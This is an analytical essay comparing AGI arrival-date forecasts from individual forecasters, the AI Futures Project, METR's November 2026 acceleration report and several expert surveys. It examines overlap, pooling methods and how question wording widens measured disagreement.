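Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts are 26 months apart at the median and 40 years apart at the 90th percentile. By January 2029, Kokotajlo's curve reaches 79% and Lifland's reaches 38%. Completing the curves as before gives an overlap of about 0.59 between Kokotajlo and Lifland, 0.67 between Kokotajlo and Halstead, and 0.85 between Halstead and Lifland. Kokotajlo and Lifland are colleagues who build the same forecasting model, but their forecasts overlap about as much as Kokotajlo's and Cotra's did in the 2023 illustration, where the medians were nine years apart.

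Kokotajlo's forecast had become both early and narrow. His 80% interval is a little over three years wide, while Lifland's is 43 years wide. A two-year gap between forecasts matters little when both intervals span decades, but it matters a great deal when one spans only about three years.

These forecasters all helped to make the model they used, yet their distributions differ greatly in width. Their comments in the fuller text of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* show that much of their disagreement is about how far to trust it. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of extrapolating coding ability gave him nearly the same date, and he made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and the possibility that a shortage of training data will slow progress. Halstead thought the model's probabilities of 70% by January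 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too high, so he cut them to 60% and 80%.

Outside this team, people who expect AGI fairly soon can disagree even more. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, put the chance of this at around 6%.

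Anthropic had not attached a probability to its prediction. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50%, which puts the two forecasts 44 percentage points apart, with an odds ratio of 16. Overlap can't exceed one minus the gap at any date, so the two forecasts overlap by at most 0.56. Greenblatt thought some of Anthropic's statements sounded more like a 25% chance, which would lower the odds ratio to about 5.

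Greenblatt thought powerful AI was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten, and he thought society was massively underpreparing for it. A survey that sorted forecasters by whether they expect AGI within ten years would put him in the same group as Anthropic. He disagreed with Anthropic about early 2027, which he thought required progress far above the existing trends. He had argued in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that most routes to full automation of AI research before 2028 involved a fairly large breakthrough.

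He also set a test for Anthropic's prediction, which he will count as false if, at the start of July 2027, AI is clearly unable to automate AI research, remote scientific work in most fields, or the great majority of remote white-collar jobs. For an earlier check, he sped up the timeline in *AI 2027* so that it reached powerful AI in March 2027. In that version, AI makes research engineers about five times as fast by September 2026 and replaces almost all of their work by December 2026.

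Greenblatt has since moved part of the way. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little below 30%, though he called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

### The November 2026 update

Several forecasters changed their minds within a few weeks in November 2026, mainly because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

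Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of their model-based ones. Such an unlikely result is a reason to think that the distributions were too narrow or in the wrong place, and the group moved them.

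Everyone who wrote the update now thinks a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had been the most bullish, with a 50% chance before 2029. Most of their simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their main model gave a median of February 2027 using only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

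The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve uses essentially the same milestone. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, his probability that it would be reached by the end of 2027 had slipped from 25% to 23% in August. If his probability is now anywhere in the 35–65% range, his odds have risen by a factor of 1.8 to 6 in under three months.

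Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel's earlier median for AI that learns on the job as well as a human was 2032. Cotra has not published a new distribution that would allow the 2023 comparison to be repeated. But Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings point to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

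Others moved less. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%", which is a small disagreement for this subject. He also said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody had slowed development.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely accepted METR's findings at first, but then disagreed more sharply. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, but many people with long timelines doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that beats experts at everything. That step may need data from other fields, which faster AI research can't supply. METR's report should not change the mind of anyone who already held this view.

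Tadepalli also doubted that AI labor explains most of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR had not ruled out this extra computing power as a major cause. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that AI made them 12 times as fast, well above the fivefold speed-up in Greenblatt's accelerated timeline. But when OpenAI asked its researchers how much computing power or staff they would give up to keep the newest models, their answers implied that AI made them only about 1.3 times as fast. Tadepalli gives reasons for thinking superintelligence in 2027 unlikely but no full probability distribution, so how much his forecast overlaps with the AI Futures Project's is unknown.

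The next table gives the probabilities for three dates. Values marked ≈ are interpolated between published percentiles. Erdil's row assumes a log-spread between 1 and 1.5 around his median, so it only illustrates what he might say.

| Forecast | Milestone | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | ≈17% | ≈50% | ≈74% |
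| Ord, spring 2026 | Could take over the world; doubles the rate of progress | ≈4% | ≈20% | ≈42% |
| Erdil, median 2045 | Full automation of remote work | 1–5% (assumed) | 8–18% (assumed) | 25–33% (assumed) |
| Greenblatt, autumn 2025 | Anthropic's "powerful AI" | at least 6% | not given | over 50% |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | ≈54% | over 90% | over 90% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | ≈34% | ≈66% | ≈81% |
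| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | ≈20% | ≈55% | ≈69% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% | not given | not given |

Rows with different milestones are only loosely comparable, and the Automated Coder rows should be higher than the rest because that event comes first. The first two rows show how much probabilities for a given date can differ even when two distributions have a fairly high overlap. Kokotajlo and Ord differ by about 30 percentage points for both 2030 and 2035, with an odds ratio of about 4 for both dates. They differ by only 13 points for the end of 2027, because both thought at the time that arrival that soon was unlikely.

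The middle of the AI Futures Project's November range is 45 to 49 percentage points above the 1–5% assumed for Erdil, with an odds ratio between about 20 and 100. This disagreement, over a date about a year away, is larger than any in the early-2026 curves.

### Has the gap narrowed since 2023?

Until the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo's and Erdil's distributions were closer together than at the time of the dialogue. Ord noted that Kokotajlo's had since moved later and Erdil's earlier. Kokotajlo reported that by April his dates had started to move earlier again. After November, whether the two distributions are closer than they were at the time of the dialogue depends on the measure.

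The following table compares Kokotajlo with Erdil at three times. The first column comes from the dialogue, and the second from their medians of 2030 for Kokotajlo and 2045 for Erdil. The third is hypothetical and puts Kokotajlo's median at the end of 2027, which corresponds to the middle of the 35–65% range, while leaving Erdil's at 2045. All the overlaps assume a log-spread of 1.

| | 2023 | Early 2026 | November 2026 (hypothetical) |
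|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median wait | 4 years | 4.5 years | 1.1 years |
| Erdil's median wait | 40 years | 19 years | 18.6 years |
| Gap in years | 36 | about 15 | about 17 |
| Ratio of waits | 10 | 4.2 | 16 |
| Overlap | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

In years, the two are less than half as far apart as they were in 2023. Measured by the ratio of waits or by overlap, they came much closer and then moved further apart than they were at the start. A wider log-spread of 1.5 raises the overlaps to 0.44, 0.63 and 0.35 but doesn't change the pattern. The milestones also changed between the columns, which could explain some of the movement.

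Some of the reversal is due to the passage of time. Kokotajlo's median in 2023 was 2027, and the hypothetical November median is the end of 2027, so he has returned to the same year. But that year was four years away in 2023 and is about one year away now. If his uncertainty has shrunk in proportion, most of his probability lies within the next few years, where a forecaster with a median of 2045 has very little.

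The overlap can therefore shrink when an early forecast becomes more concentrated, even if everyone else's dates move earlier. To keep an overlap of 0.47 with the hypothetical November forecast, Erdil would have to move his median from 2045 to the second half of 2031. He would have to move it to 2038 to keep even the 2023 overlap of 0.25.

The comparison with Ord supports the same conclusion and relies less on lognormals. His 10th percentile was three years from the spring of 2026, so he gave less than 10% to arrival before 2028. Anyone who gives 50% to arrival before 2028 is more than 40 points above him, so their overlap is below 0.60. At 65%, the top of the AI Futures Project's range, the overlap is below 0.45. In early 2026, Ord's overlap with Kokotajlo was about 0.68.

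These figures hold only if Ord and Erdil kept their earlier distributions, and the news that changed Patel's forecast may have changed theirs too. Forecasters who changed their distributions along with the AI Futures Project in November probably still overlap with it heavily. Those who found METR's report unconvincing, or irrelevant to the later steps, now overlap with the project less than they did in the spring, even though their own forecasts have not changed.

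## How widely do surveyed experts differ, and does a pooled forecast show it?

The forecasters compared so far are a few people who have written about AGI at length. Surveys reach many more people who know the field but have never published a forecast. The best known, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, collected answers in autumn 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It was still the most recent large survey of experts when Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the subject for the research organization RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

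Each respondent supplied three points on a cumulative probability curve. Half named the years by which a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half gave probabilities for three set dates. Adamczewski drew a smooth curve through each person's points and read off the probability it implied for any given year. He then combined the answers about automating every task with those about automating every occupation.

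The median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048. A quarter of the experts gave it 1% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. The odds ratio between 60% and 1% is about 150, compared with about 4 between Kokotajlo's and Ord's early 2026 forecasts for both 2030 and 2035.

The raw answers, before any curve fitting, show a similar spread at nearer dates. Among people who gave probabilities for the automation of every task, the median answer for ten years ahead (2033) was 10%, but at least 15% of them answered 0% and at least 15% answered 50% or more. For twenty years ahead, the 15th and 85th percentiles were 4% and 75%. These people all answered the same question, so differences in wording can't explain the spread. Wording does help to widen the 1% to 60% range for 2048, which combines answers to several versions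 of the question.

### Two clusters

Respondents disagreed most about when machines could take over every occupation. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one big cluster of answers near 0 and another near 1. For 2500, most people gave probabilities close to 1, but a sizeable minority still did not.

The answers about automating every task are skewed in the same direction but do not form two clusters. The two milestones should be reached at about the same time, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. The clusters in the answers about occupations may therefore partly reflect different ideas of what automating an occupation means.

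The survey's published graphs make it easy to miss how far apart the experts are. They show the average curve surrounded by a narrow 95% band, which shows how precisely the survey measured the average but can be mistaken for the range of expert opinion. To compute the band, analysts draw a random sample of respondents, in which the same person can appear more than once, and average their curves. They repeat this many times, and the band is the range that contains 95% of the averages.

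Such a band shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents. Suppose people's probabilities for some date have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. The average then has a standard error of 3.5 points with 100 respondents and 0.7 points with 2,500. With 2,500, the 95% band is less than 3 points wide, even though individual respondents disagree just as much in both cases. Adamczewski tried drawing the range that contains 95% of the individual curves, but it covered almost the whole graph, so he recommends shading the middle half of the curves.

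### Pooling many forecasts into one

A pooled forecast is one distribution made from many people's distributions. For each year, analysts usually collect everyone's probability that the milestone will have arrived by then and combine those probabilities into a single number. Together, these numbers form the pooled curve, and its shape depends on how the analyst combines the probabilities.

The original analysis of the survey used the ordinary mean of the probabilities. Adamczewski prefers the median, though he has very little confidence that it is an improvement. Other writers on forecasting recommend the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds of all n people together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability.

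This example uses five made-up experts to show how the methods treat extreme answers. Four give probabilities of 2%, 5%, 60% and 95% for some date, and only the fifth expert's answer changes from row to row.

| Fifth expert's answer | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 5% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 32% | 5% | 7% |
| 0% | 32% | 5% | 0% |

If the fifth expert's estimate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the mean barely changes, the median stays at 5%, and the geometric mean of odds falls by more than half. The median would also stay at 5% if the expert at 95% dropped to 6%. A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other experts think.

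The geometric mean of odds can't be used without adjustment on the 2023 survey, because many people answered 0% or 100%. An analyst can cap extreme answers, for instance by raising everything below 1% to 1%, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. When Adamczewski tried different caps, the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the ordinary mean once he capped answers at 10% and 90%. In effect, the ordinary mean treats a 1% forecast much like a 10% one, which is strange given that the survey asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

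An analyst could also average dates instead of probabilities, but a few huge answers distort the mean. Respondents' estimates of the number of years until there is a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated had a mean of 784,000 and a median of 70.

Taking the median gives the same pooled forecast whether one pools the probabilities for each year or the dates for each probability. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had no proof. It can be proved at least for an odd number of people with continuous, rising curves. A person gives at least a 30% chance of AGI by 2060 exactly when the date by which they give it a 30% chance is 2060 or earlier. If a majority meet this condition, the median probability for 2060 is at least 30% and the median 30% date is 2060 or earlier; otherwise, neither is true. The same holds for any other probability and year.

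Whether forecasts are pooled by mean or median changes the published results a good deal. The mean gives a 20% chance that every occupation can be automated by 2051, but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Most respondents are close to certain long before then, but the minority who still give low probabilities hold the average down. Once more than half of the respondents are nearly sure, the median is close to 100%, however low the minority's probabilities are. On every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median started below the mean and later overtook it, so it always produced a narrower distribution.

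Pooling the experts' forecasts by taking the mean produces a curve whose width combines their disagreement with each expert's own uncertainty. Taking the median instead leaves out much of the disagreement. Neither curve shows whether the experts form one group or two. If half of them give AGI a 2% chance by a given year and half give it 98%, the mean and the median are both 50%, a probability that none of them gave.

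### Separating disagreement from shared uncertainty

When the pooled curve is the mean of everyone's curves, the two ingredients can be separated exactly. The pooled curve then describes an arrival date drawn in two steps, first picking a forecaster at random and then drawing a date from that forecaster's distribution. Its variance is

pooled variance = average variance within people + variance between people's means.

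The first term is uncertainty that the forecasters have in common, and the second is disagreement.

The made-up forecasters A and B have medians of 5 and 20 years and log-spreads of 1. Each has a variance of 1 in log time, so the first term is 1. Their means in log time are ln 5 and ln 20, which are 1.386 apart, so each is 0.693 from the midpoint. The second term is 0.693 squared, or 0.48. The total is 1.48, and about a third of it is disagreement.

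That share depends on how uncertain A and B are. With the same medians, it is 66% at a log-spread of 0.5 and 11% at a log-spread of 2. It also falls from a third to 13% when time is measured in ordinary years instead of on a log scale, because B's long right tail inflates the first term. Like the mean, the variance is infinite or undefined if anyone gives some probability to "never".

The pooled curve alone doesn't show how much A and B disagree. If two other forecasters agreed completely, each with a median of 10 years and a log-spread of 1.22, their pooled curve would have the same median and log variance as A and B's. The two pooled curves would differ by less than one percentage point at every date, even though A and B are 51 points apart on the probability of AGI by the end of 2036.

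Most surveys of growth and inflation collect only single predictions, so economists have tested whether the spread of those predictions can be used to measure uncertainty. In 1987 Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros studied an American survey whose forecasters had also given probabilities, and found that the spread tended to understate how uncertain the individual forecasters were. Rich and Tracy, in their later work on the European Central Bank's survey, also concluded that disagreement is not a reliable measure of uncertainty. Forecasters who use similar models and read one another's work can predict nearly the same number while all being very unsure of it.

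For AI, the most careful split comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). It describes a panel of 339 experts, chosen from highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed them about once a month since June 2025. On many questions, the experts give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers, pool the curves by averaging them and apply the formula above.

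Across all such questions in the first three surveys, disagreement between experts made up 51% of the variance, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other 49%. Disagreement accounted for 47% of the variance in forecasts of the percentage of American working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, and 59% in forecasts of the percentage of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs that year. Among members of the public, who answered the same questions, disagreement made up 63% of the variance overall.

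These questions concern quantities such as sales and working hours. There seems to be no published split for AGI arrival dates, but a rough one can be calculated from the percentiles Adamczewski gives for the 2023 survey. Those percentiles cover the half of respondents who answered in years.

The dates by which people gave a 50% chance of every task being automated had 15th and 85th percentiles of 7 and 50 years away. If those dates follow a lognormal distribution, their variance in log time is 0.90. The median answers for the 10% and 90% dates were 5 and 50 years away, which gives a variance of 0.81 for a typical person's own uncertainty. Disagreement between people is then about 53% of the total variance. This treats the two median answers as if one person had given them. Using the 15th or 85th percentile answers instead of the medians raises disagreement's share to 59% or 70%.

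In the same calculation for every occupation, disagreement makes up between 76% and 91% of the total, which fits the two clusters. All these shares are probably somewhat too high, because percentiles leave out a few people with extremely wide curves, who would raise the average variance within people. Even so, disagreement among AI researchers looks at least as important as the uncertainty they share, and it is a larger part of the total than it is for A and B.

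Experts can also agree about when highly capable AI will arrive but disagree about what it will do. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement in a survey about the economy came mainly from different beliefs about the economic effects of such AI, and less from different beliefs about the pace of AI progress.

### Who answered

Surveys of different groups give medians decades apart, partly because the organizers chose their respondents in different ways. In one of the earlier polls, conducted in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked about 550 people when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and 170 replied. The respondents came from a conference on the philosophy of AI, two on AGI and its risks, a Greek association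 of AI researchers, and a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI.

The overall median date for a 50% chance was 2040, and the medians of the four groups all fell between 2040 and 2050. Within every group, however, the standard deviation of these dates was over a hundred years. Those figures exclude respondents who ticked "never", as 4% did for a 50% chance and 16.5% did for a 90% chance.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 found a wider gap between groups. It brought together 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts. They debated in teams for four months and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar, who reported the AI results together with the Forecasting Research Institute,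 gives these medians:

| By | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% | 2 | 3.1 |
| 2050 | 21% | 46% | 25 | 3.2 |
| 2100 | 75% | 85% | 10 | 1.9 |

The two groups were as far apart on 2030 as on 2050 when measured in odds, although the 2030 gap looks tiny in percentage points. Only 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered this question, and only five of those experts specialized in AI. The experts' median could have been very different if a few other experts had volunteered instead.

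A second question in the tournament asked when a single AI system would pass a set of tests that included a two-hour conversation with a judge trying to expose it. Superforecasters had a median of 2060 and a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. Experts had a median of 2046 and a 90% interval from 2029 to 2097. Lognormals fitted to those figures overlap by about 0.7, so the forecasts of a typical superforecaster and a typical expert mostly overlapped, even though their medians were 14 years apart.

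Forecasters chosen for their track records don't necessarily agree either. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, according to Hadshar. The tournament's superforecasters had given 1% three months earlier. Samotsvety used a different test for AGI, and ChatGPT had come out in between, but those two differences probably don't fully explain an odds ratio of about 44. The evidence so far is against the lower forecasts, since Murphy and colleagues report that the tournament's experts and superforecasters both significantly underestimated how much AI would progress by 2025.

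Groups that select themselves for their interest in AGI give the earliest dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task, among people who had chosen to take a similar online survey the year before. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on risks to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs, better and more cheaply than people.

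The middle half of these leaders gave 50% dates from 2031 to 2036, and nobody gave one later than 2045. Among the 48 who also gave a 25% date, the median was 2030. A typical respondent therefore saw a 25% chance of AGI within about four years and a 50% chance within about seven, which implies a log-spread of around 0.8. By the same rough calculation as before, disagreement accounts for only a little over a quarter of the pooled variance. The leaders agreed with one another on medians far more than AI researchers in general had in 2023, but each of them was still very unsure.

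Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because someone who expects AGI in 2080 is less likely to work in AI safety or be invited to such a meeting.

The newest survey of AGI dates is the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. Respondents forecast whether, and when, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

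Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 removes that assumption, so the experts' 25%, 50% and 75% dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065 have roughly a 20%, 40% and 60% chance. The date with a 50% chance moves to the late 2050s, so quoting 2050 as the panel's median for AGI makes its experts seem to expect AGI several years earlier than they do.

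| Group and date of survey | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 170 respondents from four groups, 2012–13 | Most human professions | 50% by 2040 |
| Tournament superforecasters, October 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 21% by 2050 |
| Tournament experts, October 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 46% by 2050 |
| 2,778 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Same survey | Every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
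| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 90% of jobs, including physical ones | 50% by 2033 |
| Panel experts, April–May 2026 | Most non-physical work, at limited cost | about 40% by 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most non-physical work, at limited cost | about 40% by 2047 |

The two 2026 surveys were only a few months apart. The typical safety leader gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033. The typical panel expert gave it only about a 20% chance by 2039, and so less than 20% by 2033. Because the two typical curves differ by more than 30 points at 2033, they overlap by less than 0.70. Neither survey's definition of AGI is clearly easier to meet, because the leaders' included physical work while the panel's allowed no exceptions among office occupations.

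Experts and superforecasters, by contrast, now give similar dates, with the superforecasters' slightly earlier. Profession also explains little of the disagreement within the panel. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers with one another on the 2025 questions relevant to the speed of AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

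Disagreement among forecasters can easily be mistaken for uncertainty, as happened with one of the panel's own results. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the first reports presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone could expect 23% of a divided panel to choose "rapid" while thinking it almost certain that progress will be slower. The institute changed the wording after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

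Forecasters' records on short-term questions have not so far shown whether to trust those who expect AGI sooner or those who expect it later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group did a little better at predicting what AI would achieve in 2025, but the difference was not statistically significant.

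The panel's most recent short-term forecasts may already have been too slow. In the spring 2026 wave, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that one model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The survey also came half a year before METR's November report on the acceleration of AI research, so we can't tell from it whether that report changed the panel's views as it changed those of Kokotajlo and his colleagues.

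## How much of the measured gap comes from wording and definitions?

The 2023 survey of AI researchers also tested the effect of wording by giving random subsets of respondents different versions of the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) pooled the answers and reported a 50% chance of automating every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Random differences between the groups are far too small to explain this 69-year gap, so most of it must come from how the survey asked the questions.

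### Tasks and occupations

The two definitions have more in common than the fact that occupations are made up of tasks. Both concern what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it, and both exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, as in 2023, the forecasts for occupations were more than sixty years later than those for tasks.

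The pooled date by which AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the date by about five times as much.

The difference is also large at nearer dates. In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median probability for twenty years ahead was 30% when the question was about every task and 2% when it was about every occupation. The odds ratio between those two is 21, compared with 16 between Anthropic's and Ryan Greenblatt's probabilities of powerful AI by early 2027.

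Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they list some possible causes. One is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This difference can't explain much of the gap. Suppose a researcher sees a 30% chance, on that assumption, that every task will be automated within twenty years, and thinks that automating every task would automate every occupation too. If *d* is the chance of a major disruption, the researcher's probability for occupations must be at least 0.30 × (1 − *d*). For that probability to be as low as 2%, *d* would have to be about 93%, and few AI researchers can think a major disruption to science is that likely in the next twenty years.

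The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before forecasting when all occupations would be automated, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

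Another possibility is that some respondents took "full automation" to mean that machines had actually replaced the workers. Sarma and colleagues read it that way in their review for RAND, describing the occupations milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording rules out that reading. If specialists can misread the question with time to study it, some respondents probably misread it in the middle of a long survey.

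### Asking for a year or for a probability

The form of the answer mattered too. The median answers from the half of respondents who gave years (the year form) and the half who gave probabilities (the probability form) were:

| Milestone | Year form | Probability form |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

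For every task, the wait for a 50% chance is twice as long in the probability form as in the year form. Interpolating between the year form's answers gives roughly an 80% chance within forty years, about 30 points more than in the probability form. With a gap that large, the two typical curves can overlap by at most about 0.7, roughly the overlap between Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts in early 2026. Changing the form of the question can therefore separate two random halves of one population about as far as these two well-known forecasters.

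The answers about occupations are closer together than they look. At fifty years, the longest horizon in the probability form, the median answer was still only 10%. Interpolating between the year-form answers gives a little over 20% at the same horizon, so the observable gap is only about 12 points.

This effect also appears for an ordinary job, so the vagueness of AGI doesn't explain it. Among people who got the probability form, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among people who got the year form, about 85% said the chance would reach 50% by then.

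*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, had already found that question form affected answers to every forecasting question. It found no clear guidance on which form gives more accurate forecasts, so it averaged the two. One possible cause of the effect is that people who doubt the milestone will ever arrive can give low probabilities in the probability form, but have to write in an enormous number of years in the year form.

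The form of the question can even affect whether people seem to have changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compared the answers of 49 people who took surveys in both 2016 and 2019. Their pooled date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was statistically significant in the probability form (p = 0.03) but not in the year form (p = 0.86). With so few people, this is weak evidence that the two forms showed different trends, but a researcher who used only one form would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one it was.

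### Disagreement or unstable opinion?

If the same researcher would answer 2% or 30% depending on which question they were asked, then two researchers who gave those answers may not disagree at all. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that experts disagree.

He combines the questions about tasks and occupations anyway. He thinks readers will remember only one number, and that publishing two lets them choose the one they like. Of the first twenty papers he found citing the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for full automation. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and none gave only the later date, for occupations. He also points out that analysts who kept tasks and occupations separate still combined the year and probability forms of the questions.

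This is a good argument for a single headline forecast, but a weaker one for measuring disagreement, because the spread of the combined answers includes the effect of the wording. Among people who got the year form, the 50% dates for every task had a variance of 0.90 in log time, assuming they were lognormal. The same assumption gives 1.23 for occupations, where the middle 70% of dates ran from 20 to 200 years away. These variances average 1.07, and the gap between the two medians, 20 and 70 years, adds another 0.39. By this rough calculation, the choice between tasks and occupations accounts for about 27% of the total variance.

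If the probability form doubles the predicted wait for both milestones, as it does for tasks, that would add another 0.12 and raise the share due to wording to about a third. The other two-thirds would come from differences among people who answered the same question in the same form.

Some of that may not be lasting disagreement, since a person's answer might also change from one day to the next. Only 10% of respondents thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task, while 44% thought they disagreed "not much". Either respondents didn't know what their colleagues believed or they weren't sure of their own numbers.

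### Different milestones and different conditions

The survey's two definitions are close in meaning, but elsewhere "AGI" can refer to quite different events. The definitions Sarma and colleagues list include doing most economically valuable work, matching a well-educated adult on tests of reasoning and memory, automating nearly all AI research, and changing society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

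They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. US factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, although software can spread much faster. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

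Forecasting platforms have the further problem that they need milestones somebody can verify. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the platforms' milestones narrower and easier to reach, and their forecast dates earlier than those in surveys.

Forecasts of different milestones can still sometimes be compared. If a harder milestone can't arrive before an easier one, nobody should give the harder one a higher probability of arriving by any given date. So if one person gives the harder milestone a higher probability than another person gives the easier one by the same date, they disagree about both milestones.

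The same reasoning can show that someone has changed their mind. In August 2026, Eli Lifland gave about a 20% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by the end of 2027. In November, he and his colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks by the same date. An AI that good could certainly replace human coders, so if Lifland's own figure is within that range, his probability for the Automated Coder must have risen by at least about 15 points.

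When the easier milestone has the earlier date, as it usually does, comparing the two dates shows very little about how much the forecasters disagree. One person could in principle hold both Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 for the Automated Coder and Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI.

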